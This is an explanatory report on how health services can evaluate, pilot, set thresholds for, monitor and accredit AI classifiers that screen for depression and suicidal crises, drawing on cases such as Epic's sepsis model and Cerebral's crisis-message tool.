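In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee (2026) opened a consultation on using AI to grade images in the diabetic eye screening programme. The committee reviews evidence when someone proposes a big change to a programme or a new technology, according to its *UK NSC evidence review process*. Because the eye screening programme already exists, the committee can take the benefit of screening as given and ask whether software can do the grading. Depression has no such programme, so the maker of an AI screener would first have to help prove that screening for depression works.

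A company has an easier argument in the United States, where screening is already recommended. It could give the same people the PHQ-9, the classifier and a diagnostic interview. If the classifier found the same cases with no more false alarms, the existing trials would arguably apply to it too. The American panel has accepted similar indirect reasoning before. In 2016, it recommended screening adolescents for depression because questionnaires could detect it and treatment helped, although no trial had compared screening with no screening (*Screening for depression in children and adolescents*, a plan for a Canadian review).

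This argument weakens the more the people flagged by the classifier differ from those flagged by the questionnaire. Developers often hope for such differences, as when Moon and colleagues' model labelled people with low PHQ-9 scores as depressed. Those people might have milder illness, not want treatment or respond to it less well. The trials did not include them as screen-positive patients, so a new trial would have to show that finding them does any good.

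Automation also removes only the smaller part of the cost that worries the Canadian panel. A classifier can score 100 people at almost no cost, but if it flags 22 of them and each assessment takes half an hour, clinicians still need 11 hours to assess them.

### What NICE and the professional associations ask for

NICE has an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which it extended to AI in 2022. The framework is not legally binding. It gives companies and NHS buyers 21 standards in five groups: design, the description of the tool's value, proof of performance, value for money and deployment. Tools are tiered by function, with stricter requirements for higher tiers, and software that informs a diagnosis or guides care is in the highest tier.

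Several of these standards require more than a validation study. The company has to describe how patients currently move through a service, how the tool would change that, and how it would affect health, costs and staff time. It needs evidence for each benefit it claims and real-world evidence that a service can achieve those benefits. It also has to agree with the evaluator on how to track performance over time. A depression screener that cut missed diagnoses but doubled the waiting list would have trouble meeting these standards. NICE can allow a product into use while the company gathers some of this evidence, as it did with Limbic Access.

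American professional associations have concentrated on disclosure and responsibility. At the FDA's November 2025 advisory meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association asked for a standard label on every AI tool, as Craven (2025), in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*, reports. The label would identify the model and state its approved uses, validation studies, training data, limitations, warnings, privacy protections and a contact. Trainum also wanted:

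- developers to work with mental-health experts and varied groups of patients
- human oversight of AI tools, with high-risk ones kept from the public
- larger studies with proper controls and standard measures
- developers to share the responsibility that now falls mainly on doctors

A standard label would make two screeners much easier to compare, particularly if it had to include the reference standard, the threshold and the share of people who get no result. However, a clinic could not tell from the label whether patients do better when they use a screener.

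Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association was more concerned with products that companies sell for one purpose and people use for another. Wright cited a survey in which 48.7% of American respondents with a mental-health condition had used a large language model for psychological support in the past year. The association wants regulators to consider how people actually use a product as well as its stated purpose, and to require stronger evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. Wright also asked for a public register of products, including those that the FDA has chosen not to regulate actively.

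### How few devices have outcome trials

The evidence these bodies want is rare for medical AI of any kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues found it for three of 1,357 devices. They combined the FDA's list with a radiology association's catalogue, then searched for publications that mentioned a device together with an outcome such as death or readmission. They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and searched for publications that cited those numbers.

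Of the 34 devices linked to a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Twenty-five of the trials had 500 participants or fewer. Seven trials concerned screening. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and none reported them by language, a serious gap for tools that analyze text. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

Twenty-eight of the trials mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for a health benefit. Trials like those of Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, which measured agreement with specialists, would fall in this group however well they were run. A trial that mainly measured quality of life, or symptoms that affect daily life, would have counted as patient-centred.

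The search may also have missed trials because some FDA summaries were not available in full. The team did not compare AI devices with other devices, which may be no better tested. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective. It also gives no separate figures for psychiatry, which it includes in a mixed group of 88 devices. An outcome trial would make little sense for some products, such as software that sharpens an image. But missed trials are unlikely to explain a gap this large. In an earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found few trials, with randomised trials reported for six of the 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023.

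Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Investors reward clearance, insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves health, and a model may be out of date before a long trial ends. They propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and, after clearance, a trial that measures patient outcomes in at least 2,000 people at several centres.

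A trial of a depression screener that compared everyone in a screened group with everyone in an unscreened group would need about 12,600 people by the earlier calculation, so 2,000 would be too few. The design that the Canadian panel rejected would need fewer people. The classifier would score everyone, and researchers would randomize whether the clinician saw the flag. They would then compare only flagged people, among whom the average benefit is about 0.95 points, instead of 0.21 across everyone screened. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the trial would need about 430 flagged people per group, or roughly 4,000 people in all.

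This design also avoids a weakness of the questionnaire trials, in which the comparison group still answered questions about their mood, which may have prompted some of them to seek help. A classifier can score existing messages without asking people any questions. If both groups had access to the same treatment, any difference between them would be due to the flag. The hard part is ethical, because researchers would have to decide in advance when to reveal a hidden flag for suicidal thoughts.

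## Testing the tool locally and watching it in use

Most services that buy a screening classifier will have no outcome trial, and often no external validation on patients like theirs. They therefore have to test how it performs with their own patients and staff, but many hospitals do not. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), 61% of American hospitals that use AI had checked its accuracy locally, and 44% had checked it for bias on their own data. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor.

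### A warning from sepsis

The best-known example of what can go wrong comes from outside mental health. In 2018 Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. An outside test in 2021 found that the model missed two-thirds of cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats these figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled the outside tests and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

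Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

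A tool's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A classifier that scores every message a patient sends has the same problem. The company may report accuracy per patient while staff deal with alerts per message, so a buyer should ask for both per-patient and per-message results.

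### Reading the label against local patients

The easiest check is to compare the tool's label with a description of the people the service saw last year, including their ages, their languages, the share who had the condition, how they reached the service and what they wrote. It is a problem if the label covers only adults and the clinic takes 16-year-olds, or if the tool was validated on referral letters and the clinic wants to screen chat messages.

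The service should also count the people for whom the tool will give no usable result. Epic's new sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model became reliable. A text classifier might similarly fail on voice notes, one-word replies or messages in a language it does not support.

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems and companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises buyers to ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the buyer's setting. It also advises settling in the contract who will monitor the tool. The contract should also require notice of every update,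 including those that a regulator has authorised in advance under a change control plan.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent test, or shadow deployment, the tool runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends testing the tool on the institution's own past records as well. Testing on past records is quicker, but how a team selects them can distort the result.

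Patients of Cerebral, an American telehealth company, send chat messages to their clinicians. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's own classifier for messages that suggest suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence. A filter first discards any message that contains none of 275 words and phrases. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability of a crisis from the wording of each remaining message.

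| | Past messages | Live messages, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

The tool flagged almost all the past messages and looked nearly useless. The team had added messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis, and many of these were bleak without being crises themselves. Live messages were mostly short and ordinary, so they were easier for the tool to rule out. To check this plausible explanation for the difference, the team removed non-crisis messages at random until crises were as common as in the first test. The AUROC fell to 0.82, which is odd because random removal should leave it roughly unchanged.

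The 97% specificity in live use seems to cover only messages that got past the word filter. Crises are so rare that a specificity of 97% across all messages would make only about 15% of alerts correct, yet specialists judged 66% correct. Across all messages, specificity was about 99.7%.

The sensitivity is less certain. Cerebral counted a crisis as missed only if other staff noticed it and told the crisis team, and it assumed every other unflagged message was harmless. Cerebral found 17 misses this way. The filter had discarded four of them, which used phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". But one table in the paper lists 28 crises among the discarded messages. If that number is right, the filter alone missed 5% of crises.

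Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee was more cautious with a model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt from diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits. It ran the model silently before using it to alert anyone. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, report that the model performed well in non-psychiatric settings among 77,973 patients, but its performance varied between settings. They advise recalibrating such a model before using it in a new setting.

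### Comparing the output with local assessments

A silent test needs an independent label for each case. Two clinicians should label the same messages without seeing the tool's output, and a third can settle disagreements. Cerebral's specialists could see that the tool had flagged a message, because they recorded their verdicts by pressing a button on the alert.

A service can easily check a tool's alerts but will have trouble finding the crises it misses. Suppose a service receives 10,000 patient messages a week, of which 50 indicate a crisis, and the tool has 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It leaves about 9,654 messages unflagged, and two or three of them are crises, roughly one in 3,900. Staff who read 1,000 unflagged messages at random would probably find no crises, but that result would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the tool would be missing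 29 crises a week, and its sensitivity would be 62%.

Two targeted searches each find more of the tool's misses per hour of reading than a random sample does, though neither finds them all. Staff can read every message that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. They can also start from a crisis that came to light another way, such as through a call to the duty clinician or a letter from an emergency department, and check how the tool scored the patient's earlier messages.

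A silent test also creates an ethical problem, because the tool may flag a suicidal message without anyone seeing the flag. A small review team should read the flags every day and act on any immediate danger. The flags stay hidden from the clinicians whose ordinary practice the test is measuring.

### Setting the threshold to the staff available

The silent test shows what each threshold would cost. In the service with 10,000 messages and 50 crises a week, the choice might look like this:

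| Each week | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 97% | 85% and 99% |
| Crises flagged | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Crises missed | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| False alarms | 298.5 | 99.5 |
| Total alerts | 346 | 142 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 30% |

With the lower threshold, the tool finds five more crises a week but raises 199 more false alarms, or about 40 for each extra crisis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the service would accept to avoid one miss. Cerebral asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, who settled on 20, which makes the higher threshold better. The lower one is better for a service that would accept more than 40. Accepting that many does not seem excessive when each check means reading a short message and the alternative is leaving a suicidal patient in an ordinary queue.

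A service may not have enough staff time to act on that preference. If an alert takes five minutes on average, the lower threshold needs about 29 hours of work a week and the higher one 12. Keeping one person on duty day and night provides 168 hours a week, so either threshold is feasible. If every alert requires a half-hour phone call, the lower threshold needs 173 hours, more than the 168 available. The service could then have one person read each alert quickly and pass on only the worrying ones for a call.

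Too many false alarms can also make staff careless. With the lower threshold, about six in seven alerts are false. If tired staff dismissed one in ten of the alerts about real crises, the service would respond to 85.5% of crises. The higher threshold flags almost as many with less than half the alerts. A pilot should therefore measure how often staff dismiss a true alert. Some systems limit repeat alerts about the same patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour limit would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts, though it could not make them more accurate. Such a limit is risky for crisis messages because a patient's second message may be much more serious than the first.

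### Deciding who reads each flag, and how fast

Every flag needs a person in a named role to read it, a time limit, cover for nights and holidays, and a second person who gets the alert if the first does not respond. At Cerebral, alerts appeared in the crisis specialists' chat channel with the patient's message and a link to their record. The software collected new messages every ten minutes, and the specialists usually dealt with an alert within a minute. The daily median time from message to review ranged from 8 to 13 minutes, so most of the delay came from the software's schedule.

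Cerebral compares this with an average of more than nine hours before the tool. That average comes from an internal analysis of chat messages in general, so the improvement for crisis messages may be smaller. The study did not measure whether patients came to less harm. Staff also kept reading unflagged messages as usual, a safeguard that a service might be tempted to drop once the tool seems to work.

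How the alert reaches a clinician can matter as much as the model. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). In a random half of these, a pop-up interrupted the clinician. In the others, a notice appeared in the patient's summary panel and the clinician could ignore it.

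| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so the passive notice had no visible effect. The pop-up worked much better, but clinicians still chose to assess fewer than half of the patients it flagged, and they documented only about half of the assessments they chose to make. A service that planned its staffing on the model's sensitivity alone would greatly overestimate how many people at risk it would reach. The trial was too small to test whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts.

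Some newer tools respond to a flag without a clinician. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong that had not yet reached a clinical trial. When a user types an expression such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", the software suspends the conversation and displays crisis hotlines. Clinical staff review the chatbot's content and responses weekly. One advantage of a word list is that it stays the same when the underlying language model changes. But Cerebral's much longer list still missed people who phrased their distress differently, and software that responds to the word "death" will also interrupt someone grieving for a parent.

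### Going live in stages

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) puts a small pilot after the silent test, followed by wider use and regular audits to decide whether to keep, change or retire the tool. A service might start with one team during weekday hours, when senior staff are available, and add nights and other teams only after the first stage meets its targets.

An organisation with many clinics can learn more by randomising the order in which they adopt the tool. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the tool at a different time, so researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those that have not. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a planned trial of this kind for a suicide-risk model in three large health systems. The usual process in these systems begins with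 the PHQ-9 and may end there if a patient skips the form or denies suicidal thoughts. A model based on records could prompt a clinician to look further even then.

IHI's *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. The service should write them down before the pilot and name someone who can switch the tool off without waiting for a meeting. For the service with 346 expected alerts a week, reasonable grounds for a pause might be:

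- more than 400 alerts in a week, which chance alone would rarely produce
- fewer than 10% of alerts correct for two weeks running
- two flagged crises in a week that nobody reads within 30 minutes
- a missed crisis that leads to serious harm, or a change to the model without notice

The service has to keep its old way of finding crises working, or it will have nothing to return to when it pauses the tool.

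### Monitoring a live tool

Local changes can make a live tool less accurate. A new contract may bring in university students, who write differently from older patients. If a clinic adds "if you feel suicidal, call this number" to its automatic replies, the tool may flag every patient whose message quotes that line. The supplier may also replace the underlying language model, which means running the private test set again.

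Staff can spot problems soonest by tracking figures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the number of messages, their length and language, the share the tool cannot score and the share it flags. They should expect some random variation. If the tool averages 346 alerts a week, weekly counts of about 310 to 380 would be normal. Weekly or monthly totals are more informative than daily ones. At Cerebral, daily sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% in a single month, but there were only about 18 crises a day, so two misses were enough to produce the lowest figure.

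Testing a tool on subgroups takes even longer because each subgroup has fewer cases. Cerebral analyzed patients aged 18 to 21 separately, partly because of their slang, and found a sensitivity of 98%. This estimate was based on only about 40 crises, so the confidence interval was wide, from 87% to nearly 100%.

**Outcome data may arrive late or never.** A person flagged for depression may wait weeks for an assessment, and another hospital may treat a suicide attempt without the service learning of it. In the Vanderbilt trial, the model gave the 561 patients an average risk of about 3.3% of attempting suicide within 30 days, which implies about 19 attempts, but their records showed none. Clinicians assessed too few of these patients for prevention to explain the difference. The trial cannot show whether the model greatly overestimated risk in neurology clinics or the records missed attempts.

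**The tool affects the data used to judge it.** Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of their study's definition of sepsis, so the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. In mental health, a clinician may ask a flagged patient about depression and record a diagnosis, while nobody asks a similar patient who was not flagged. Measured accuracy then rises even if the tool has not improved. When a flag leads to care that prevents a suicide attempt, the flag looks like a false alarm and measured accuracy falls.

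Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced. A mental-health service can check its rate of new diagnoses in the same way. For a depression screener, it can also give a small random sample of patients the same assessment whether or not the tool flags them, which is the most direct way to remove the distortion caused by assessing flagged and unflagged patients differently.

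### Reporting harm

The Joint Commission and CHAI want organisations to treat AI errors like other patient-safety events. Staff should record each error internally and, where appropriate, send details without names to an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also report the error to the FDA through its reporting system. British services can report problems with a device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

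Sharing under the American guidance is voluntary and confidential. This may make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes, but voluntary reports cannot show how often a tool fails. They are especially likely to leave out missed cases, because a clinician who never saw an alert has no reason to think the software was involved. Incident forms should therefore include a question about whether an AI tool had processed the patient's messages or records. Cerebral's policy of sending every crisis message to one team, however staff found it, also helps identify missed cases. Reports should also cover harm from false alarms, such as an unnecessary emergency visit to a patient's home.

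### What accreditation of the service covers

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for how hospitals use AI, covering governance, data management, bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. CHAI (2026) had published playbooks a few days earlier to help organisations qualify. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The programme does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

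URAC, another American accreditor, asks for more detail about testing. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026) sets out its standards for adopters, which include testing and monitoring the tool where staff use it, checking that it suits the local population, training users and telling patients about it. Applicants submit their plans for review, and URAC does not expect a small health centre to have the same arrangements as a large academic hospital. Griffin, who runs URAC, described the accreditation as a "gold star" showing that an independent auditor had found the AI trustworthy (Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*). But URAC states on its website that accreditation does not certify an AI system's safety or effectiveness.

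In England, the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. The supplier provides most of the evidence. A related safety standard, DCB0160, requires a clinical safety officer at the organisation adopting the software to oversee an assessment of what could go wrong locally and keep a hazard log. For a crisis classifier, the log should include the hazard of missing a suicidal message. Neither the criteria nor the standard sets a minimum sensitivity.

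All three schemes therefore mainly check an organisation's processes. An organisation could have a committee, a monitoring plan and trained staff, and still use a classifier that misses half of its patients' crises, although a good plan should eventually reveal this. A patient or commissioner interested in accuracy should ask for the results of the local test and the number of cases behind them. Small clinics with too few cases of their own could pool results with others that use the same product, provided that they all follow one protocol and each still checks its own threshold.
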